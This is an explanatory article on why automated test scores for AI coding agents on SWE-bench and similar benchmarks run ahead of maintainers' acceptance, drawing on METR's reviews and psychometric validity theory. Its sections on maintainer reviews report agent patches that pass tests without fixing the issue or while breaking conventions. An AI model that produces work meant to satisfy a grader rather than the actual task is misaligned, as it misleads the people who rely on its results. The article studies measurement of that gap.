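# Why automated benchmark scores stay ahead of expert judgment as AI agents improve

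## What a benchmark score stands in for

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring how a system performs on them. Developers use benchmarks to compare models and track progress from year to year. Many recent benchmarks test AI agents, which are language models with tools to act on a computer. An agent can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps before it submits a result, which a program usually grades. The people who would have to use the work judge it by their own standards and often accept less of it than the program passes. Psychologists faced the same difficulty with school exams and aptitude tests long before language models existed, and their theory of measurement, psychometrics, supplies most of the terms needed to think about it.

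### One task, from request to review

The difference is easy to see in software, where the same code can be judged both ways. In stdlib, a large open-source library for the programming language JavaScript, anyone may post an *issue*, a public note that reports a bug or requests a feature. Anyone may also answer an issue with a *pull request*, a proposed change to the code. A *maintainer*, one of the people responsible for the project, then merges the change or sends it back.

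One stdlib issue requested a function that extracts part of a text without splitting any visible character. JavaScript's built-in function can split a family emoji, for example, because computers store the emoji as several codes joined together. The issue gave the new function's name and its three inputs (the text, a start and an end), and linked to a related part of the library.

A human contributor wrote the function and 26 test cases for it. A test case is a short program that runs the code on a known input and compares the output with the right answer. In one, the text is three emoji, a tulip, a family and a pointing hand, and the function must extract the middle one intact. Other cases cover empty texts, negative positions and an end point beyond the end of the text.

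METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an AI agent's attempt at the same job. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, gave the issue to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The agent started from the library as it was before the human's change and never saw the human's tests. METR then ran those tests on the agent's version, which passed them all.

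A benchmark repeats this procedure many times. To build *SWE-bench*, the best-known one for code, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged and that both resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without the human's fix and dropped every case in which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. In each task, the model receives the issue (195 words on average) and the code (438,000 lines on average) and must produce a *patch*, a file listing the lines to change.

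Two groups of tests decide whether a patch resolves a task. The *fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. The *regression* tests pass both before and after the human's fix, and they check that a patch hasn't broken what already worked. One task from the web framework Django shows why both are necessary. The issue reports that Django accepts usernames with a stray line break at the end, and the human fix changes the end of two search patterns. A fail-to-pass test for it would submit such a username and check that Django rejects it. A careless patch could pass that test by rejecting every username, but it would then fail a regression test that submits an ordinary one. The median SWE-bench task has 51 regression tests. A task counts as resolved only if the patch applies cleanly and every test passes, and a model's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

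A benchmark evaluation would end there. METR also read the agent's stdlib patch as a maintainer might, and judged that the project could not merge it without substantial extra work, which METR estimated at 15 minutes. The core function was correct, but the agent had not written adequate tests of its own, the documentation was missing or below the project's standard, and the formatting broke the project's rules. The code was also wordier than the human's, did not use an existing library function that would have done part of the job, and checked its inputs needlessly.

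None of these faults could have changed the test result. The 26 tests run the function and check its output, so missing documentation doesn't affect them, and neither do missing tests that the agent should have written. The reviewers here were METR's own staff, and stdlib's maintainers might have been stricter or more lenient. In a later study, METR recruited working maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to make the decision themselves.

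### Why a program does the grading

Even if the maintainer's decision is what matters, asking for it every time would cost too much. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers check the SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 of the sounder ones as a new set, SWE-bench Verified. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, for a total of more than 5,000 reviews. That was a one-time expense, but expert grading of the answers would be a recurring one. A developer who wanted to try ten versions of a model on the 500 tasks would need 5,000 patches reviewed, and another 5,000 for the next ten versions. Few people know a given project well enough to review its patches, and those who do are busy maintaining it.

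A test suite, by contrast, is quick and inexpensive to rerun, and its results are repeatable. The SWE-bench project runs its tests inside Docker, software that gives every patch the same isolated environment, so two laboratories grading the same patch should get the same result, whereas two maintainers might disagree. The wish for inexpensive grading also affects the choice of tasks. Jimenez and colleagues wanted problems that were hard for models and easy to verify, and code with unit tests met both conditions.

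*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 81% of them scored at least some answers by exact match with a stored solution, while 13% used human ratings and fewer than 2% relied on human ratings alone.

The SWE-bench paper warns that passing tests is not enough to guarantee reliable work, because code from language models is often less comprehensive, efficient or readable than code by people. OpenAI points out in a separate analysis that developers wrote the tests to check particular changes and did not intend them as a general standard that any correct solution would meet.

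### The score and the thing it should predict

The test result on the stdlib patch is a *proxy score*, an automated grader's result that takes the place of a judgment that is harder to obtain. The *criterion* is the outside outcome that a proxy score is supposed to predict. For agents' work, it is usually *expert acceptance*, a qualified person's decision that the work is usable as it stands. A *construct* is the ability or quality that a measurement is meant to capture and that nobody can observe directly, such as skill at software engineering. Passing 26 tests and getting a maintainer's approval are both evidence of that skill.

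*Reliability* is the share of the variation in a measurement that is not random error. In the simplest model, each observed score is a true score plus some error, and reliability is the variance of the true scores divided by the variance of the observed ones. If the scores of a group of models have a variance of 100 and error accounts for 20 of it, reliability is 0.8. Benchmark scores contain random error even when the test suite always returns the same verdict on the same patch, because a model's score also depends on which tasks went into the benchmark and on how the agent happened to proceed on that run. METR's agent passed the tests on 38% of its 18 issues from stdlib and the Python project hypothesis, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 points. Expert judgments also contain error, since a different reviewer, or the same reviewer on a different day, can judge the same patch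 differently. Random error from either source weakens the correlation between score and criterion, an effect called *attenuation*.

*Criterion validity* is how well a score predicts the criterion. For single patches, it depends on whether experts accept those that pass the tests more often than those that fail. For whole models, it depends on whether the model with the higher score also gets more of its work accepted. A score can have high validity and still differ from the acceptance rate. Suppose three models pass the tests on 40%, 60% and 80% of tasks, and experts accept 20%, 40% and 60% of their work. The correlation is perfect, but anyone who reads the score as the share of usable work overestimates that share by 20 points for each model.

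The classic account of these ideas is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). When a tester cares only about some outcome, called the criterion, the procedure is simple, they wrote: give the test, measure the criterion separately on the same people, and compute the correlation. An employer may use a test of moving blocks without caring about blocks, provided that the score predicts good work. Validation is harder when someone interprets the score as a measure of an underlying quality, such as anxiety or intelligence, that no single outcome adequately defines. The tester then needs what Cronbach and Meehl called construct validation, which means working out what else should be true if the test measures that quality, including which other measures it should agree with and which it should be unrelated to, and then checking each prediction.

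Their argument also gives a reason to question the criterion itself. People first judged heat by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer because its readings roughly agreed with touch. They later came to trust it over touch because different observers got the same reading from it, and samples of one material melted at almost the same reading. So when a test suite and a maintainer disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong. In the stdlib case, the reviewers have the stronger claim because anyone can check whether the documentation is missing. Whether code is too wordy is more a matter of taste.

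### Two ways a test goes wrong

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, brought these ideas together in a 1989 chapter and a shorter 1995 article. The article, *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, identifies two main threats to the meaning of a score.

*Construct underrepresentation* is a test's failure to cover part of what it is meant to measure. A driving test held only in daylight, for example, gives no direct evidence about driving at night. *Construct-irrelevant variance* is differences in scores that come from something other than what the test is meant to measure. A mathematics test written in long, tangled sentences partly measures reading, because weak readers lose marks on problems they could otherwise have solved. Irrelevant influences can also raise scores, as in Messick's example of a reading passage that some candidates already know well.

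Both threats occur in code benchmarks, and they can push the score up or down. To be accepted, the stdlib patch needed working code, tests, documentation and tidy formatting, but the automated grader checked only whether the code worked. Each further requirement can lower but not raise the share of patches that qualify, so this kind of underrepresentation leaves the score above the acceptance rate. A test that requires a function name the issue never mentions lowers the score, because it fails patches that an expert might accept. Having the human fix in a model's training data inflates the score. OpenAI's audit found these last two faults in SWE-bench Verified.

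What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct, which Messick called a "tricky and contentious issue". Skill at explaining mathematics is irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader ability to use mathematics. Similarly, documentation is irrelevant to whether an agent can write a correct function, but it matters to whether the agent can produce a change that stdlib would merge. The 26 tests, which METR considered very thorough, measure the first ability well but fall short as a measure of the second. METR adds that stdlib and hypothesis are large, mature projects with high standards, and that much other software doesn't need to meet them. The same tests could therefore cover nearly the whole criterion in a weekend project but miss a good part of it in stdlib.

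An incomplete test often works for people because their skills tend to come together, so an examiner can infer something about the skills that weren't tested. Someone who drives well by day can probably manage at night, and a programmer whose code passes all of stdlib's tests has probably picked up the habit of writing documentation. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue that medical licensing exams rest on decades of observing human candidates, and that there is no compelling reason to think the same exams serve the same purpose for a language model. Benchmark designers often don't address this question. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity.

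Meanwhile, scores have climbed steeply. The best model in the original SWE-bench paper resolved 1.96% of the tasks in 2023. By February 2026, the top score was 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which is easier because reviewers had removed many faulty tasks. Yet maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing patches that METR showed them, which were written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Why do experts still reject so much of what passes, and does the gap between scores and expert judgment really stay the same?

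## How maintainers judged code that had passed its tests

The stdlib patch came from a pilot study that METR published in August 2025. METR had recently run a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them. That result was hard to reconcile with the models' benchmark scores, and METR suspected that automated scoring partly explained the discrepancy.

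The pilot used 18 issues from projects in that trial, 15 from stdlib and 3 from hypothesis. Human maintainers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve them. The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, but METR's staff read 15 of its patches and judged that none could be merged without changes.

That result rests on only four patches that passed the tests. The other 11 of the 15 failed, so a benchmark would have marked them as failures too. Even if maintainers would accept half of this agent's test-passing patches, they would reject four in a row by chance one time in sixteen.

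The four patches that passed their tests show what a test suite can miss. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three broke formatting or similar rules. In one, the core function was wrong even though every test passed. METR estimated, very roughly, that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix one of these patches, about a third of the time a human took to do the whole job. Documentation and formatting faults were about as common in the patches that failed the tests as in those that passed. This suggests, though only weakly with so few patches, that passing the tests was a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the work.

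### Blind review by four maintainers

In March 2026, METR published a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* ("PR" is short for pull request). This time, four active maintainers reviewed the code: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one from pytest, a testing tool. Their projects account for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, and the models' test scores on those 95 were close to their scores on the full set. The tasks were much smaller than in the pilot, with human fixes that changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 before.

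The patches came from runs by Epoch AI, a research group that tests models independently. The runs used five models released between June 2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5 from OpenAI. The maintainers reviewed 296 of the agents' patches, 265 of which had passed the tests.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where the projects normally handle pull requests, with a copy of the code from when the issue was open. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had got towards something they could merge. They saw several attempts at the same issue, but never two in the same batch. METR found no sign that this repetition made them stricter. Acceptance changed by 1.6 points per batch, with a standard error (the typical size of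 a chance error) of 3.7.

The reviews differed from ordinary ones in two ways. The projects' *continuous integration*, the automatic checks that normally run on every pull request, would not work on such old versions of the code, so the maintainers had to rely on METR's statement that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had properly instructed the agents to write any. This favored the agents, since missing tests alone would have disqualified all four passing patches in the pilot.

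The maintainers knew that some patches came from people, but not which ones. A survey of 239 practitioners in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) gives a reason for this precaution. If a documentation update had passed the automatic checks, 85.4% were likely to accept it without asking for an explanation when a human wrote it, and 66.9% when an AI did. People may behave differently in practice, however. Sabău (2026), in *Investigating Agentic AI Contributions on “Good First Issues” in Open-Source Projects*, submitted 90 agent-written pull requests to 45 live projects and found that disclosing the use of AI made no meaningful difference to acceptance within the same kind of project. The blinding in METR's study was also incomplete, because a maintainer could have recognised an AI's habits or remembered a human patch that the project had merged years before.

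METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this assumption, it had them review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. The 31 patches were not a random sample, and OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found tests that fail correct solutions, so the assumption may understate the agents' performance. A correction based on the one issue in 27 barely changed the results.

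The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. This *human baseline*, the rate at which the same experts accept comparable human work, suggests that their decisions were noisy. METR adjusts for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by the baseline, so if maintainers accept 34% of a model's work, its adjusted rate is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

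### How much they rejected, and why

Test scores were on average 34.9 percentage points higher than the share of work that maintainers accepted. After the adjustment, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7.

METR's summary of the study is that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing patches. This figure is adjusted for how often maintainers also rejected human work. Without the adjustment, they rejected more than 60% of the passing patches. The five models passed the tests on about 56% of the issues on average, and subtracting the raw gap leaves about 21% that maintainers accepted. The *conditional acceptance rate*, which is the share of work passing the automated grader that experts also accept, was therefore a little under 40%. Dividing it by the human baseline of 0.68 gives an adjusted acceptance rate of about 55%, and so a rejection rate of about 45%.

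Because a patch that failed the tests counted as rejected, the raw acceptance rate could not exceed the test score, so the gap's size matters more than its direction. The gap is many times its standard error, but that standard error doesn't include uncertainty in the human baseline, which is based on only 47 patches.

The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is unclear whether pytest's larger gap reflects higher standards in the project or a stricter maintainer.

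To check whether maintainers were rejecting good work over minor flaws, METR applied a softer criterion, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this criterion. The models' adjusted rates were still only about half of their test scores, so most of the gap does not come from patches that narrowly missed.

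The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some patches did not properly fix the issue, some fixed it but broke other code, and some worked but were too wordy or ignored the project's conventions. All of these patches had passed their tests, even though tests are meant to catch the first two kinds of problem.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Maintainers accepted far more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the newer model also produced more patches that passed the tests without solving the problem. Acceptance barely rose with Claude Opus 4, although many more of its patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, although it passed about as many tests as the best of them.

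Some of the rejected patches might have been accepted after revision, but each agent had only one attempt and never saw the maintainer's comments. Human contributors usually revise and resubmit their patches after reading such comments, and the 47 human patches were the final versions that the projects had merged. The study therefore compares agents' first drafts with people's final versions, and METR warns against treating it as a contest between the two. The study also used a single agent setup, and METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the quality faults.

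### The same patches measured in minutes

METR often expresses a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length and finds where it crosses 50%. SWE-bench Verified gives task lengths only as ranges, so METR took a midpoint for each, such as 30 minutes (the geometric mean) for a task of between 15 minutes and an hour. It fitted one curve to the test results and another to the maintainers' decisions.

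| Model | Patches that passed the tests (95 issues) | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. GPT-5's figure dropped from 39 minutes to 2, which put it level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model more than a year older.

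These ratios describe the same decisions as the halved success rate, though they look far worse. If success falls slowly as tasks get longer, even a moderate drop in the success rate moves the 50% point to much shorter tasks. The exact minutes are also uncertain because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths. Some of the horizons lie outside the range of most of the data, and a 2-minute horizon is partly an extrapolation. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon, but it says its interval for the difference in growth rates between the two horizons is too wide to take seriously.

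### Did acceptance keep up with the scores?

Acceptance rose over the period, but more slowly than test scores. After the adjustment, the difference in growth was 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. Combining METR's raw and adjusted figures gives a rise of about 28 points a year in test scores and about 18 in adjusted acceptance.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 20 points a year and just includes zero. Without the adjustment, the difference is 15.5 points a year with a standard error of 4.6, a much firmer result. The strength of the trend therefore depends partly on the scale, and also on which patches the calculation includes. The table gives the adjusted figures in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. A plus sign in the last column means the gap widened.

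| Patches included | Average gap | Change in the gap per year |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | +9.6 (5.5) |
| State-of-the-art models only (without GPT-5) | 20.6 (3.0) | +4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | +21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | +23.7 (10.5) |

The average gap persists in every row, but the trend is less consistent. Removing GPT-5 cuts the yearly change in the gap by more than half and doubles its standard error. GPT-5 came late in the period and combined a high test score with low acceptance, so it widens the distance between the two trend lines at the end. In scikit-learn, the gap appears to shrink instead, although that estimate is also close to its standard error.

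Even these standard errors understate the uncertainty in the trend. They account for chance in the reviews of these five models but not for the choice of models, and five others from the same months might have given a different slope. METR treats the slower rise in acceptance as only weak evidence.

### The claim that merge rates stood still

*Are LLMs not getting better?*, an essay on the blog Entropic Thoughts, used the same data to make the much bolder claim that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It left out the test scores and considered only the five merge rates, the share of each model's work that maintainers accepted. These rates appeared to its author to rise once, towards the end of 2024, and then stay flat.

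The essay tests three descriptions of the merge rates: a line that slopes gently upwards, a single step, and a constant. It uses leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting each description to four of the five models and measuring how badly it predicts the fifth. It repeats this for each model and averages the squared errors into what it calls a Brier score, where lower is better. The line scored 0.0129, the step 0.0117 and the constant 0.0100, so the best of the three ways to predict a model's merge rate was to take the average of the others.

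The three scores are closer than they look. The typical miss, which is the square root of the score, is about 11 points for both the line and the step and 10 points for the constant. With five models, a difference of about one point is very weak evidence for preferring the constant.

The release dates also put the line at a disadvantage against a constant, which has no slope to estimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before the next model, and the other four appeared within about seven months of one another. When the method drops Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it fits a line to the other four and extends it back over a longer period than they cover, so small errors in their rates become a large error in the prediction.

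The winning model, a constant rate over the whole period, also does not account for the step that the essay describes or the large rise in acceptance that METR reports between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It most likely beats the step model because five points are too few to support anything more complicated than an average.

Commenters objected to the choice of models. The five include both mid-range and flagship products, and GPT-5 is the only one from OpenAI, so its low acceptance rate may reflect OpenAI's models more than its release date. The three Sonnet models allow a fairer comparison over time, and their time horizons based on the maintainers' decisions rise from 2 minutes to 6 and then 8.

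Even if the merge rate were truly flat, the models could still be improving, because a patch with one serious fault is rejected just as a patch with five is. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the merge rate hardly changed, but many failures shifted from code that didn't pass the tests to code that worked but was badly written. Maintainers would probably find the badly written code easier to fix.

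The essay has a better case for a narrower claim, that test scores showed steadier progress in 2025 than maintainers' judgments did. Across the four models from that year, the number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 63, while acceptance by maintainers showed no clear upward trend.

### Reviews of newer models

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most recent model in the study, dates from September 2025. The Entropic Thoughts essay mentions claims of another jump in ability since then, but notes that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for later models. That still seems to be the case. The March review appeared in *Notes*, METR's list of shorter studies, which had no follow-up by 16 November 2026.

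In 2026, Sabău's experiment submitted code written by GitHub Copilot to working maintainers. Those who responded cared mostly about code quality and correctness, much as in METR's study. But most of the unmerged pull requests went stale without an explicit rejection. A merge rate from live projects therefore depends on whether anyone has time to review the code, as well as on how good it is. The experiment also compared types of project and disclosure, rather than reviewers' judgments with test results.

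Other groups have tried to automate the maintainer's judgment. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had maintainers write the conditions for merging and used an automated pipeline to apply them. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* is easier to compare with METR's results because it reports two figures for each model on the same tasks. The *basic solve rate* is the share of attempts that pass every check that the code works. The *tasteful solve rate* is the share that also pass quality checks, such as whether the code is bloated or departs from the project's usual practice.

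Newer models still have a sizeable gap between their basic and tasteful rates, but a larger share of their working code passes the quality checks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 has a basic rate of 41.1% and a tasteful rate of 16.8%, so about 41% of its working code passes. Its later GPT-6 Astra has rates of 60% and 36.8%, which raises that share to about 61%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 has rates of 46.8% and 18.1%, while Claude Opus 5.5 has a basic rate of 61.8% and the highest tasteful rate, 39.3%.

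Two language models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4), not maintainers, judge each patch by comparing it with an expert's solution. Snorkel AI set the pass marks with the help of human reviewers. Ehrenberg (2026) reports in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* that the judges' scores agreed well with human experts' scores, and that replacing a single judge with the pair made the verdicts more consistent and lowered the scores by about 4%.

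## What it means for the gap to stay fixed

METR's reviews covered five models, too few to show whether the gap was growing. The answer also depends on what "growing" means. The gap between test scores and acceptance rates can stay the same in percentage points while the ratio between them shrinks. It can also widen every year even if experts rate the passing work as highly as before.

### Two numbers behind every gap

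Let p be the pass rate on the automated grader and q the conditional acceptance rate, the share of passing work that experts also accept. If experts never accept work that fails the tests, they accept pq of all the work, and the gap between score and acceptance is

p − pq = p(1 − q).

This is the share of all tasks on which the work passes the tests and an expert turns it down anyway.

If q stays at 0.5, experts always accept half of the patches that pass. The gap is then 10 points for an agent that scores 20%, 20 points for one that scores 40%, and 40 points for one that scores 80%. When the benchmark saturates, with scores near 100%, the gap levels off at 1 − q, or 50 points. That is five times the gap at a score of 20%, yet a passing patch is still just as likely to be usable. Rising scores are enough to widen the gap, even if nobody games the tests or raises the standard.

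If the gap itself stays at 24 points, roughly METR's average after the adjustment for the human baseline, experts accept 16% of all the work at a score of 40%, so q is 0.40. At 60% they accept 36%, and q is 0.60. At 80% they accept 56%, and q is 0.70. As the score rises from 40% to 80%, the agent passes 40 more tasks in every hundred and experts accept 40 more, so each extra pass adds an extra acceptance. A report that the gap "hasn't moved" would be true of this agent, but it wouldn't show the large improvement in the work that passes.

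If experts would accept a share r of the work that fails the tests, the gap becomes p(1 − q) − (1 − p)r. METR found a wrongly failed patch on one issue in 27, which puts r near 0.04 and reduces the average gap by less than 2 points. Other benchmarks may need a larger correction because their tests can be too strict, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out. If p is 0.2, q is 0.7 and r is 0.1, the gap is −2 points, so experts accept more work than passes the tests.

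### What METR's counts predict

METR did not compare its trend with these two cases, but its counts allow the comparison. The five models' pass rates were 32%, 54%, 63%, 64% and 66%, which average 56% and rise by about 28 points a year. The average adjusted gap of 24.2 points is 43% of the average pass rate. If q never changed, the gap would always be 43% of the pass rate, so it would widen by about 12 points a year (43% of 28), compared with the 9.6 points a year METR observed.

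The same calculation works for two other versions of the data. Both leave out the adjustment for the human baseline, and the second also uses METR's softer criterion of being more than 80% of the way to mergeable.

| Version of the data | Average gap (points) | Predicted widening per year, if q is constant | Observed widening per year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for the human baseline | 24.2 | 12 | 9.6 (5.5) |
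| Unadjusted | 34.9 | 18 | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Unadjusted, softer criterion | 23.8 | 12 | 12.3 (4.0) |

A constant q fits all three versions to within half a standard error. This is a consistency check, not an independent test, because the predictions and the observed trends come from the same reviews.

A constant gap fits the data less well. In the data adjusted for the human baseline, the observed widening is 1.7 standard errors from zero, too little to rule out a constant gap. In the unadjusted versions, it is more than three. The two results are compatible because the gap cannot stay constant both with and without the adjustment while scores rise. If adjusted acceptance rose by 28 points along with scores, raw acceptance would rise by only 68% of that, or 19 points, and the raw gap would widen by 9 points.

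Entropic Thoughts proposed a third possibility, that the merge rate is flat. The raw gap would then widen as fast as the scores rise, by 28 points a year, which is well above the observed 15.5.

None of this shows that q was the same for every model. It must have fallen between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, because many more patches passed but acceptance barely rose. GPT-5 also had an unusually low q. Without GPT-5, the predicted widening is 11 points a year and the observed widening is 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1, so the estimate is consistent with a wide range of trends. In scikit-learn the gap seemed to shrink, which a constant q cannot explain if scores there rose as they did overall, though that estimate is also very noisy. Averaged over the five models, the data seem to fit a constant rejection rate among passing patches better than a constant gap in points.

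### One starting point and four fixed gaps

Besides points and ratios, a gap can be expressed in log-odds or as a time lag. The *odds* of passing are the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing, and *log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds. Log-odds stretch both ends of the percentage scale, so a rise from 95% to 97.4% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 67%, since each doubles the odds. A lag is how long acceptance takes to reach the scores' current level.

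Each case in the table starts with an agent that passes 40% of tasks and has 16% of its work accepted. The table shows the gap in percentage points at higher scores if one quantity stays fixed.

| What stays fixed | Gap at a score of 40% | Gap at 80% | Gap at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points (24) | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Ratio (experts accept 40% of passing work) | 24 | 48 | 57 |
| Log-odds (a difference of 1.25) | 24 | 27 | 11 |
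| Lag (12 months, with scores rising 2 points a month) | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Each row is a reasonable definition of "fixed". Except for the ratio, the definitions give similar values in the middle of the range. Near the top their values differ widely, so they are easiest to tell apart on a benchmark that is almost saturated.

In the log-odds row, the gap in points widens and then narrows for a reason known from school testing. Ho and Reardon (2012), in *Estimating Achievement Gaps from Test Scores Reported in Ordinal "Proficiency" Categories*, explain that the difference between two groups' pass rates depends on where the pass mark lies. The difference is largest when the mark falls midway between the groups' typical scores, and it shrinks towards zero when nearly everyone passes or nearly everyone fails. The test suite and the maintainer can be thought of as two pass marks on one scale of quality,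 with the maintainer's higher. The gap in points is small for a weak agent, which clears neither mark, and for a superb one, which clears both, even though the marks have not moved.

Converting pass rates into standard deviations, as Ho and Reardon describe, removes this effect, and converting them into log-odds nearly removes it. The conversion to standard deviations works only if both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, or would after the same change of scale. In American national test data, gap trends on the converted scale still varied widely with the pass mark. For agents, it is doubtful that quality lies on a single scale. If documentation is a separate skill that never improves, the gap will follow the ratio row, and perfect test scores won't close it.

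Ratios add a complication because they can compare either successes or failures. *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) gives the example of a test that 20% of one group and 37% of another fail, so the second group's failure rate is 1.85 times the first's. If the examiner lowers the pass mark until 5% and 13% fail, that ratio rises to 2.60, while the ratio of the pass rates falls from 1.27 to 1.09 and the difference between them falls from 17 to 8 percentage points. Changing only the pass mark therefore widens the gap by one measure and narrows it by the other two.

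Absolute and relative gaps also move in opposite directions in real statistics. Between 1950 and 1988, the difference between Black and white infant mortality in the United States fell from 17.1 to 9.1 deaths per 1,000 births, while the Black rate went from 64% above the white rate to 107% above it (Moonesinghe and Beckles, 2015, *Measuring health disparities*). The paper's algebra also applies to benchmarks. When scores and acceptance both rise, the gap in points has to grow by the same percentage as acceptance to keep their ratio constant. If it grows more slowly, the relative gap narrows.

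If the aim is to measure ability rather than count patches, a higher score usually means a better model, but equal steps in score may not be equal steps in skill. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, Bond and Lang (2012) tried different scales for children's reading scores, all of which kept the children in the same order. On some scales, the gap between Black and white children didn't grow from kindergarten to third grade, and on others it grew twice as much as on the published scale. Log-odds have the same problem. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* discusses an index from Epoch AI that converts benchmark scores to ability with a logistic curve, the curve behind log-odds. A rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two, but those distances depend on the choice of curve, and other curves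 can fit the scores just as well.

One remedy Bond and Lang discuss is to tie scores to an outcome that people care about, such as later earnings. Expert acceptance is such an outcome, because a ten-point rise in acceptance means ten more usable patches per hundred tasks, whatever it implies about ability. For practical purposes, p and q are therefore the most useful pair to report. A project can use them to work out how many patches will pass and what share of those its maintainers will have to send back, and anyone can calculate the points, ratio or log-odds from them.

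Measuring a lag requires more information, because a lag depends on the history of the scores. In *A New Measure of Disparities in Development* (1987), the economist Pavle Sicherl presented distance in time as a measure of inequality between countries, to complement the usual static measures. METR's time horizons allow a rough estimate of the lag for code. Based on maintainers' decisions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 8 minutes in September 2025. Based on tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of 4 minutes in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 31 minutes in February 2025, so maintainers' acceptance lagged the test scores by between 7 and 15 months. GPT-5's maintainer-based horizon of 2 minutes was below every test-based horizon in the study, so its lag was more than 13 months, but how much more is unknown.

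Joel Becker, who co-wrote the METR study, treats the gap as a delay, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. He argues that abilities double every three to six months, so even two- to tenfold gaps close fast. At that pace, a twofold gap takes three to six months to close and a tenfold gap takes 10 to 20 months. That helps anyone waiting for a particular level of usable work, but scores will also rise in the meantime, so the gap between the newest model's score and its acceptance rate could be as wide as ever. The argument also assumes that acceptance improves as fast as scores do, which METR's data cannot confirm.

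### Right order, wrong level

A grader that adds 20 points to every model's acceptance rate still correlates perfectly with the experts, but so do some other graders. Suppose experts accept 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of the work of four models, and we compare that grader with two others.

| Grader | Scores for the four models | Correlation with experts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 20 points | 40, 50, 60, 70 | 1.0 | 20, 20, 20, 20 |
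| Doubles | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 1.0 | 20, 30, 40, 50 |
| Scrambles | 30, 20, 50, 40 | 0.6 | 10, −10, 10, −10 |

A buyer who wants the best model can trust either of the first two graders. The third grader is right on average, but a buyer who relied on it would choose the second-best model. Subtracting 20 points corrects the first grader's scores and halving corrects the second's, but no such adjustment can correct the third's.

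Both graders' scores have a correlation of 1.0 with expert acceptance, although the first has a constant gap and the second has a constant q of 0.5. A perfect correlation therefore cannot show whether the gap is fixed or growing.

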